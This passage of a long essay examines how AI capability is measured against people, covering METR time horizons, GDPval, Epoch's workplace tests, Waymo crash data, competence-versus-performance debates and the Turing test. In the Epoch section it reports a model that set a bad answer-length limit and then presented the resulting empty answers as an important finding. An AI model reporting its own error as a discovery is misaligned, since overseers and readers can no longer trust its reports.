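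In November 2026, METR published a fuller update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year, compared with a little over three at the earlier rate.

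### Hours from different task sets

The horizons of one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026 were measured on different tasks, so the doubling time they imply, about 4.2 months, may be misleading. It is longer than METR's own figure. If a new task that takes people ten hours is harder for models than an old task of the same length, horizons measured on the new tasks will be shorter even if the models have not changed. An earlier revision of METR's tasks lowered the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from nine minutes to four.

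Forecasts can go wrong in the same way. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March considered this much too low. The January forecast was for results on the old tasks, so the 27 hours that METR reported in November does not show that it was right.

The measured speed of progress also depends on which tasks are used. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and found that the models' time horizons doubled about every 70 days. Their own tasks gave a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024. They suspect that the difference comes from the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. SWE-bench's estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which may make the easy tasks in particular look too short. Weak models mostly solve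 easy tasks, so their horizons would come out too low and the later rise too steep.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their models' work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts dramatically overestimate what AI can do in real research. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, since the METR figures are estimates converted from a different index of benchmark scores, but this probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where the surroundings change during the work, than on tidy ones of the same length. A 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable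 answers is therefore weak evidence that a model could take over three or four days of ordinary office work.

### Whether longer means harder

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines, which isn't true of arithmetic. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers by hand takes a long time, but a computer does it instantly.

On METR's tasks, though, the link is strong. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success, plausibly because longer tasks contain more steps at which to fail. If a model gets each ten-minute step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a one-hour task 53% of the time and a four-hour task only 8% of the time. Learning to recover should therefore lengthen the horizon, and the researchers saw signs of this. In 12 of 31 sampled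 failed runs, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. A later OpenAI model, o1, did so in 2 of 32.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly harder for the models. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

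This weakens one of the measure's main attractions, which is that hours look like a proper unit. An ordinary benchmark score can rank two models but can't show how far apart they are, a complaint that *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes about AI testing in general (the "y" is the vertical axis of a graph). Hours are a proper unit of human time, but an hour represents different amounts of machine ability at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

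Individual tasks depart from the pattern in both directions. By early 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), jobs that Cotra says would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Around the same time, Claude Opus 4.6, with its horizon of about 12 hours, failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which take people minutes. The harness explains part of that failure, but the games also lacked instructions, whereas a compiler has an exact specification and a programmer can test it at every stage. Kwa and colleagues likewise saw models struggle on tasks that gave no clear feedback or required them to search for information. How well a task is defined seems to affect models' performance separately from its length.

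### Whose hours

METR mostly timed people who were skilled in their field but had never seen the problem they were given. An employee who has worked on the same software for years is much faster. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a few repairs to METR's own code, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

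Suppose a model succeeds at half of the repairs that take a contractor three hours, and a maintainer does the same repairs ten times as fast. The model's time horizon is three hours if measured in the contractor's time and 18 minutes if measured in the maintainer's. A firm that would otherwise hire a contractor should use the three-hour figure. A maintainer deciding whether to delegate a repair should use the 18-minute figure and also allow for the time it takes to explain the job.

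Completion times also varied a good deal from person to person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's averages also leave out failed attempts. Accounting for these attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which makes sense, since an attempt abandoned after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest.

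The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If everyone METR timed had been twice as slow, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task would change the doubling time. For instance, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The people who did the easy tasks would then have needed more than the recorded times to do the long ones, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

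Time horizons are also uncertain because some of the human times behind them are guesses. In the data that Nguyen and Fithian used, an expert estimated 29% of the human times because METR had no valid measurement. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common for the longest tasks, on which the newest models' horizons depend most.

### Work that a professional would accept

Human time measures the size of a task but leaves open who decides whether the result is good. METR's main tasks have answers that a program can check, and models probably look best on such tasks because developers can also train them automatically on similar problems. For its November update, METR tried some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers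 considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design tasks, however, some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on paid work and has professionals judge the results. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs and completed each one, producing, for example, a legal brief. Other members of the same occupation then compared the professional's version with a model's, without knowing which was which. At release, judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of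 the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had reached about 71% on the same measure.

GDPval counts ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals can score above 50%. If graders called a fifth of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly, it would score 60%. The score also doesn't show whether the model's work is usable, because a client might reject both versions or be content with the weaker one.

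The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to the choice of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy, since AI's effects are very uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This is a reasonable way to compare expensive models, but it departs from the employment test, whose strength is the wide range of jobs it covers. GDPval is broader than GDPx but still covers mainly work done at a computer, so neither benchmark includes Nilsson's example of a roofer's helper.

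Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, uses acceptance in a stricter sense. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades a model's changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would merge them into the shared code. A maintainer may reject a working change because it is too hard to read or duplicates something the project already has. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. On METR's coding tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. Writing code that works is evidently a different target from writing code that a maintainer wants. A human baseline would make the 49.1% easier to interpret, because maintainers also turn down many changes that people submit.

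Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks that its staff regularly do themselves, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. Staff graded the results against the requirements that a colleague's work would have to meet. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work scoring 65% still fails, because Epoch would reject it or send it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A report with that mistake could meet most of the other requirements and still mislead its readers.

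*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November and that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The result again depended on which people the models were compared with. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not of an employee, when they analysed a data centre.

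No model passed any task, but before publishing the October results Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers remove every task that a model masters, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The test is also small and reflects one employer's taste. Even so, the results show how a model can have a horizon of 27 hours and still not be ready to replace a researcher for an afternoon. METR's figure means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks of that length whose answers a program can check, while Epoch wants every requirement met, including those that only a colleague would notice.

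### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving is a paid job in which crashes, a measure of bad work, appear in public records. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compares its cars with human drivers by counting crashes. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, according to Waymo's analysis as reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

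"Comparable" refers mainly to where people drive. Waymo's researchers set out the method in an earlier analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They used police crash records and mileage estimates from the areas where Waymo operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human crash rate to allow for unreported injury crashes. This last step favours Waymo, but it can't account for the result. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, leaving out the correction would reduce an 82% advantage to about 73%.

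The human figure includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right group for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, because those drivers are on its roads and the taxis would replace some of them. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional would want the professional's crash rate instead. Both decisions can be made without knowing whether the car drives as a person does or guessing which tasks are hard for machines.

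The comparison is less informative about rare events. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, 270 million miles would produce only about three, too few to compare deaths reliably. An average can also hide situations that most people would handle better. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

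## Why equal scores need not mean equal abilities

A city can use Waymo's crash rate without knowing how the cars recognise a cyclist, because crashes are what the city cares about. A claim about an ability needs more support. When a program matches people on a test called "reading comprehension", it is tempting to conclude that the program comprehends what it reads. Written out, the argument is:

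1. The machine scores as well as people on the test.
2. When people score well on the test, the ability explains their scores.
3. Whatever explains good scores in people also explains them in the machine.
4. Therefore the machine has the ability.

Comparing scores can be unsound, as the ImageNet retest showed, and people sometimes pass tests by cheating. But most mistakes come from assuming that a machine's good score has the same explanation as a person's. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, then licenses them for every road in the country. This works because generations of drivers have shown that people who can handle a few ordinary junctions can mostly handle the rest, but nobody has that experience with a new kind of machine.

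In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses it to show how developers can game such tests by working out the general solution themselves and writing it into the program. The program's score then reflects the programmer's intelligence.

A model may score well on a test because its training data included the questions or similar ones, which lets it match familiar patterns without reasoning more generally. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this point in 2024 in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a reply to a headline in *Nature*. A model can also exploit accidental clues. One program that identified malignant skin tumours in photographs relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, since photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include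 one. And while a person's test score tends to predict success outside the test, a model's score may not.

These problems are reasons to check a score before relying on it, but not to dismiss it. New questions can show whether a model memorised the answers, and cropping out the rulers can show whether it used them as a shortcut. Memorisation can't explain every success, however. When AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026, the training data contained no proof to copy.

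### Performance and competence

Inferring inability from failure assumes that anything with the ability would have passed. Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished *performance*, what somebody does on a test, from *competence*, what they can do under suitable conditions. A student may perform well without competence by copying the answers, or know the subject but perform badly because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give these examples and object that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, discounting their successes while taking their failures at face value.

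In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that such comparisons neglected the distinction between performance and competence altogether. He asked for *species-fair* comparisons, which put people and machines under similar constraints, as good experiments comparing animal species do. Drawing mainly on existing experiments in image recognition, he recommended giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task where the same version would burden the two unequally.

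One such limit is that people see sharply only in the middle of their view, while a network receives every pixel equally well. Somebody can therefore alter a photograph in ways that mislead the network but that people can't see, and people then avoid being fooled partly because their eyes are weaker.

An image classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels. Shown a meaningless pattern, it can't answer "just a pattern", so it may call it a pinwheel. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen, and people often guessed correctly. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalysed the data and found weaker agreement, which was still above chance but depended heavily on the choice of images. Some of the machine's strange answers therefore result from having to pick a label from the list, but many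 remain strange even when people face the same choice.

The notion of competence is easy to misuse, because people can blame any failure on poor conditions. That explanation is credible only when someone identifies the condition, changes it and gets a better result, as OpenAI did in the ARC-AGI-3 harness dispute by letting its model keep its reasoning.

### Anthropocentric bias

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner says that critics are very sceptical about what machines can do but hardly question the human performance they compare it with. He calls the resulting bias *anthropofabulation*, which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, critics often cite invented facts as a sign that chatbots don't understand, but people invent facts too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues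 (2026) report that when four people answered a question about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a wider *anthropocentric bias*, which is judging a machine by human standards without a reason to apply them. They distinguish two kinds. *Auxiliary oversight* is assuming that a failure always shows a missing competence, even though it may have another cause. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is dismissing a success because the machine's method differs from the human one.

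They identify three kinds of cause that auxiliary oversight misses. One is an irrelevant demand in the task. To learn whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The model then has to understand the question and report a judgement as well as track the grammar. The researcher can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, which Hu and Frank found often gives better results. Such demands can also fall unequally on people and machines. In one experiment, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

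Too little computation is another cause. Millière and Rathkopf describe a test sentence about somebody who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. An experimental model called Huginn favoured "jars" after a few steps of internal processing and, without any retraining, the correct "glow sticks" after more.

The last cause is interference inside the model. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with its results on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers.

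It isn't always clear which of a test's demands are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Language models did well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without running code. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, and note that people can look back at the alphabet as they count. But one could equally argue that the puzzle was meant to test applying a rule to an unfamiliar order. Letting the model count with a program would show whether counting was the obstacle, but not whether counting is part of the ability.

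Their example of mechanistic chauvinism involves a model that adds by a general procedure that people don't use. Such a model would be competent at addition, however unfamiliar its procedure, whereas a model that had only stored a huge table of sums would not be, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

People are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from text that people wrote, so one might argue that human thought is the only proper yardstick. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a place to start looking, but they don't require a model to resemble people. A definition of reasoning that required neurons, they argue, would exclude every computer in advance and make experiments pointless. They seem right about what to call an ability, but their argument doesn't settle how a researcher can tell that a method is general, which is hard to do from the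 score alone.

### Shape, texture and shared mistakes

A machine's unusual method matters in practice when it fails where people's methods don't. The best-known case comes from a 2019 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who used software to repaint photographs so that, for instance, a cat's outline had an elephant's skin. People saw each picture briefly and chose among 16 categories. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% matched the shape. For ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, the figure was about 22%.

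An elephant's outline and skin appear together in ordinary photographs, so accuracy on those photographs can't show whether a network relies on shape or texture. A drawing has the outline without the skin, so a network that relies on texture does poorly on it. When researchers trained the same network on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, it followed shape about 81% of the time and was more accurate on many kinds of distorted image.

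Later work suggested that the finding reflected particular training methods more than machines in general. In 2020 Katherine Hermann and colleagues showed that blurring and recolouring the training pictures made networks rely more on shape. In 2023 ViT-22B, a very large Google model, followed shape in 87% of cases when shape and texture conflicted. The cat with elephant skin is therefore evidence of how networks of the 2010s saw, rather than of how machines see in general.

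Researchers can also look for different methods without making special pictures, by checking whether people and machines get the same items wrong. Some overlap will occur by chance. *Error consistency* corrects for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they agree on 0.86 of the items, κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. On a test of 100 pictures, they would then share three of their ten mistakes, compared with the one expected by chance. With both scores still at 90%, κ would be 1 if they shared all ten mistakes and about −0.11 if they shared none.

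Geirhos's group applied the measure to people and networks in 2020. Networks of quite different designs made very similar mistakes, but the mistakes of networks and people overlapped little more than they would by chance. By 2021, models trained on far more pictures had come closer to people, though a gap remained.

Kappa doesn't reflect which wrong answers were given, so a person who mistakes a cat for a dog counts as agreeing fully with a machine that mistakes it for a kettle. It also becomes unreliable when both observers are nearly perfect, because there are few mistakes to compare. People don't all make the same mistakes, so it is more useful to compare the kappa between a person and a machine with the kappa between two people than with 1.

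### When people retake the benchmarks

The comparisons so far treat the answer key as correct. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, tested this assumption by giving existing AI benchmarks to people. They distinguish human-level performance from *human-like* performance, which also requires errors, doubts and disagreements similar to people's. For example, a machine that solves equations perfectly, but by a method unlike any person's, is human-level but not human-like.

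The study drew 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement, humour, and what other people believe. The 117 participants gave 2,685 responses. They moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with an answer, instead of picking one, and then rated their own confidence. On average, people agreed with the answer key 69.7% of the time.

| Benchmark | Answer options | Agreement with the key |
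|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% |
| BigToM (other people's beliefs) | 2 | 82% |
| Irony | 2 | 73% |
| Dark humour | 2 | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72% |
| Social IQA (everyday situations) | 3 | 68% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 53% |
| Social support | 3 | 45% |

Some of the answer keys look doubtful. In one Social IQA question, Jan searches a house because she fears that a robber is inside. The answer "was afraid of criminals" is marked correct as her reason, and "be safe" is marked wrong, but most participants thought all the options were very likely. On other questions, people split into two confident groups, with hardly anyone unsure. This happened with the remark "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one", which is listed as ironic in the key. Averaging the answers to such a question would wrongly suggest that everybody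 was unsure.

A model that scored 100% on these benchmarks would therefore agree with the answer keys far more than people do. A model that scored 70% would match the human average, but might disagree with the keys on entirely different questions than people do. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers, especially where no answer is objectively correct.

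But the low figures also have causes other than bad keys. For Social support, the researchers counted slider positions up to 33 as "unsupportive", 34 to 66 as "neutral" and the rest as "supportive", so someone who found a kind remark mildly supportive and chose 60 was counted as disagreeing with the key. They call the 45% below chance, but with three options chance is 33%. On questions about what a character believes, a person who disagrees with the key may have made a mistake. The ambiguous stories received only four responses per question, far too few to show how opinions vary. The study gives good reason to distrust single answers to subjective questions, but less reason to distrust answer keys in general.

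### Tests calibrated on people

A test whose questions have good answers can still measure something different in a machine than in a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving a language model an intelligence or personality test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean that it had died.

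Psychologists choose the items of a test by studying how a particular population answers them. Before using the test on a new group, they check for *measurement invariance*:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait (such as extraversion), y for a given level of the trait, g for group membership, and F for the distribution of answers. The equation means that among individuals with the same level of the trait, group membership makes no difference to how they answer. If membership does make a difference, the two groups' scores are not comparable, even when they are equal.

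Equal averages are especially easy to get on a personality test. A model might answer every statement with "agree a little", which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. About half the statements are reversed (agreeing with "is quiet" counts against extraversion), so the scorer converts those 4s to 2s and the average comes out at about 3. In one reference sample, average human scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a program that ignored the questions would get normal-looking scores.

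Sühr and colleagues looked more closely at the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things," which is meant to reflect a trait called open-mindedness. Its *loading*, a measure of how strongly the answers follow the trait, was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

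The demonstration is weaker than the argument, because a hundred runs of one model are more like one person retaking a test a hundred times than like a hundred people. One person's varying answers wouldn't reproduce the pattern found across a population either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. The demonstration also used a model from 2023. Still, anyone who claims that a machine has an IQ or a personality needs to show that the test works on machines, and a score alone is not enough evidence of that.

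Romero and colleagues, who want to put people and machines on a common scale, reply that the two tend to fail on the same sorts of items, provided that researchers find a good measure of difficulty. Models succeed less often on harder sums and anagrams, and on METR tasks that take people longer. If the same measure predicts both human and machine failures, a common scale is possible.

This is good evidence that a ruler can predict success, which is often enough, but weaker evidence of a shared trait. A steeper hill slows both a cyclist and a lorry, so the gradient helps to predict both speeds, but nothing in the lorry corresponds to the cyclist's tired legs. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models on 19 kinds of simple question and found that the kinds people found hardest tended to be easiest for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64.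 People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Relative to their other scores, people did much better than models at counting objects and reading text in pictures. However, the researchers had picked questions that some model failed, so the reversal may not hold for questions in general.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Those questions come from Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026 to find out how reliably models do simple things. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

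The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, or sixteen correct answers in total. On this score, the same five models averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

A small weakness lowers a score sharply under this rule. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its ordinary score for that question is 83%. But only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those tries avoid the mistake, so its chance of four right answers is one in three. Its score for the family is also one third, even if it never errs on the other three questions.

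Still, 86% is better than it sounds. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models' mistakes are evidently concentrated on a few questions. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while there were only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

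Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying capability, since they solve nearly every family at least once in sixteen tries. That is a low bar, which someone answering yes-or-no questions by coin flip would clear almost every time. Across the models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and success on a neighbouring question doesn't show that it could have solved those. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, which is better evidence that it has the ability but uses it unreliably.

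Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Some imbalance was likely because 58% of the questions include pictures, but extra reasoning also hardly helped on visual questions. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Too little computation therefore seems to explain the mathematical and symbolic failures but not the visual ones.

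People made mistakes on these questions too, although the title suggests that anyone can answer them. Four people, working without tools, tried the original question in each candidate family and were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved, and on those people were right 90.8% of the time. On a single try, the best models were more accurate than a typical participant. Nobody measured how often a person would get all sixteen answers right. If mistakes were random, a person who was right 90.8% of the time would do so in about a fifth of cases, but people's mistakes are probably not random, and the true figure may be much higher. It would be hard to measure fairly, because a person, unlike a model, would remember the question from the previous try.

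## Whether human ability is the right measure of intelligence

There may be no good reason to measure a machine's intelligence against people. Giving both the same questions under the same conditions does not answer this objection, and neither would a better experiment. Bats catch moths in the dark by listening for echoes, and a psychologist who tested bats only on what people do well would never discover this ability.

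### The case for the human yardstick

People are the one example of broad intelligence that everybody accepts. The same person can learn to cook, drive, keep accounts and comfort a friend, and people can agree that this takes intelligence without defining it. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore treat human abilities as "a key reference point" and think a machine with all our mental abilities would be a "philosophical milestone".

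Using humans as the example of intelligence leaves open which of their features matter. Dietrich and colleagues complain that researchers often define human intelligence as whatever most people have. They cite a list of five prominent features of human intelligence, including language, tool use and solving problems in many areas. The list's compilers found some form of each in other species. The human example supports the conclusion that a machine able to do everything people can do would be broadly intelligent, but it doesn't show that a machine needs all of these abilities to be broadly intelligent.

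Another argument is that a scale needs a reference point its users understand. James Watt rated his steam engines in horsepower because his customers used horses and knew what one could do. But people differ a great deal, and Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all define AGI by comparison with humans without saying which humans. Horses differ too, so engineers fixed one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, which let them rate engines without using a horse. A representative sample of adults could fix a human scale in a similar way, but the example suggests that users may need the familiar reference point only at the start.

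Many decisions, and at least one large contract, also depend on whether a machine can do what a person does. Scientific American describes an October 2025 agreement that lets Microsoft keep the right to be first to use OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI announces that it has reached AGI. A panel of experts must verify the announcement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the panel can hardly avoid comparing machines with people.

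Yet the experts have to do this only because OpenAI's definition refers to people. Most practical decisions concern a single kind of work, such as driving a taxi, and require comparing a system with people at that work rather than measuring its intelligence. Burnell and colleagues warn that their tests of mental abilities can't replace testing a system in the work it will do.

### The comparison with flight

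For centuries, people who wanted to fly copied birds. They built flapping wings, and some added a beak. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford called this sensible for its time, because nobody knew how birds stayed up or which parts a builder could leave out. They argue that progress came when builders stopped imitating birds and worked on separate engineering problems. The Wright brothers studied lift, power-to-weight ratio, lateral stability, and the control of pitch and yaw one at a time, using equipment that didn't resemble a bird, such as box kites and a launching catapult.

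Experimenters discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by working with artificial wings. Only afterwards did they recognise it in a gull's wing, which helped to explain how birds fly. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but all of them would fail a test that required them to fly just like a bird, because none can land on a branch.

Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, concludes that AI needs an account of intelligence that refers to neither humans nor machines, much as aerodynamics applies to both birds and aeroplanes. He adds that engineers who imitate people are building "intellectual statues" when users need tools. Hayes and Ford likewise see no shortage of human intelligence and say they would be glad to have several "useful idiot savants" to mow the lawn and prepare their taxes.

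The analogy with flight is a good argument against imitation as a goal, but a weaker one against people as a yardstick, because the pioneers of flight already had other yardsticks. They could time how long a glider stayed up and weigh what it carried, without comparing it to a bird. AI has no agreed measure of intelligence in general. Whitby asks for one but finds only tentative proposals, such as requiring an intelligent thing to form clear goals.

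The comparison with flight also oversimplifies the history, because the Wright brothers did take one principle from birds, though they didn't copy the rest of the animal. In a letter of 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers controlled their own aircraft by twisting its wings too. AI has borrowed even more heavily from people. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, which has produced broader abilities than any earlier method, although nobody had to copy the brain in detail.

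### French's objection to imitation tests

The cognitive scientist Robert French (1990) turned the comparison with flight into a parable about an island where seagulls are the only things that fly. Two philosophers can't agree on what flying is, so they devise a Seagull Test. They follow a seagull and a machine on radar screens, and they will accept that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which. A machine that passed would certainly be flying, but a helicopter or a bat would fail even though both fly.

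French also thought that Turing's imitation game could not test intelligence in general. An interrogator could ask how suitable "Flugly" would be as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most English speakers have an opinion, though nobody ever taught them one. French called such questions *subcognitive* because the answers depend on associations below the level of conscious thought. An interrogator who had surveyed people beforehand could check which player's answers fitted the survey. French argued that such questions would always expose a computer that had not experienced the world as people do. He thought no change to the game could fix this, because people's bodies, associations and reasoning are too closely interwoven.

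In 2001 Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could give human-like answers to subcognitive questions by counting how often words appeared together on 350 million web pages. A reply, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, showed that the program failed even on simple ones because it ignored context and the relations between words. That result is a poor guide to current language models, which extract much richer patterns from text than counts of neighbouring words.

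French may therefore have been wrong about what machines can learn without a body, but his objection to the test doesn't depend on that. Questions about Flugly would also expose a brilliant visitor from another planet, whose wrong answers would have nothing to do with how well it thinks. French later proposed, in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), dropping the test and building machines that would never pass it but could talk with people in a meaningful and informative way.

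### Machines that passed

Whitby predicted that machines would probably never pass the imitation game, partly because nobody would have much use for one that could. Commercial chatbots have now passed versions of it. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments by Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, published in May 2026, in which an interrogator chatted with a person and a model side by side for five minutes and then judged which was human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

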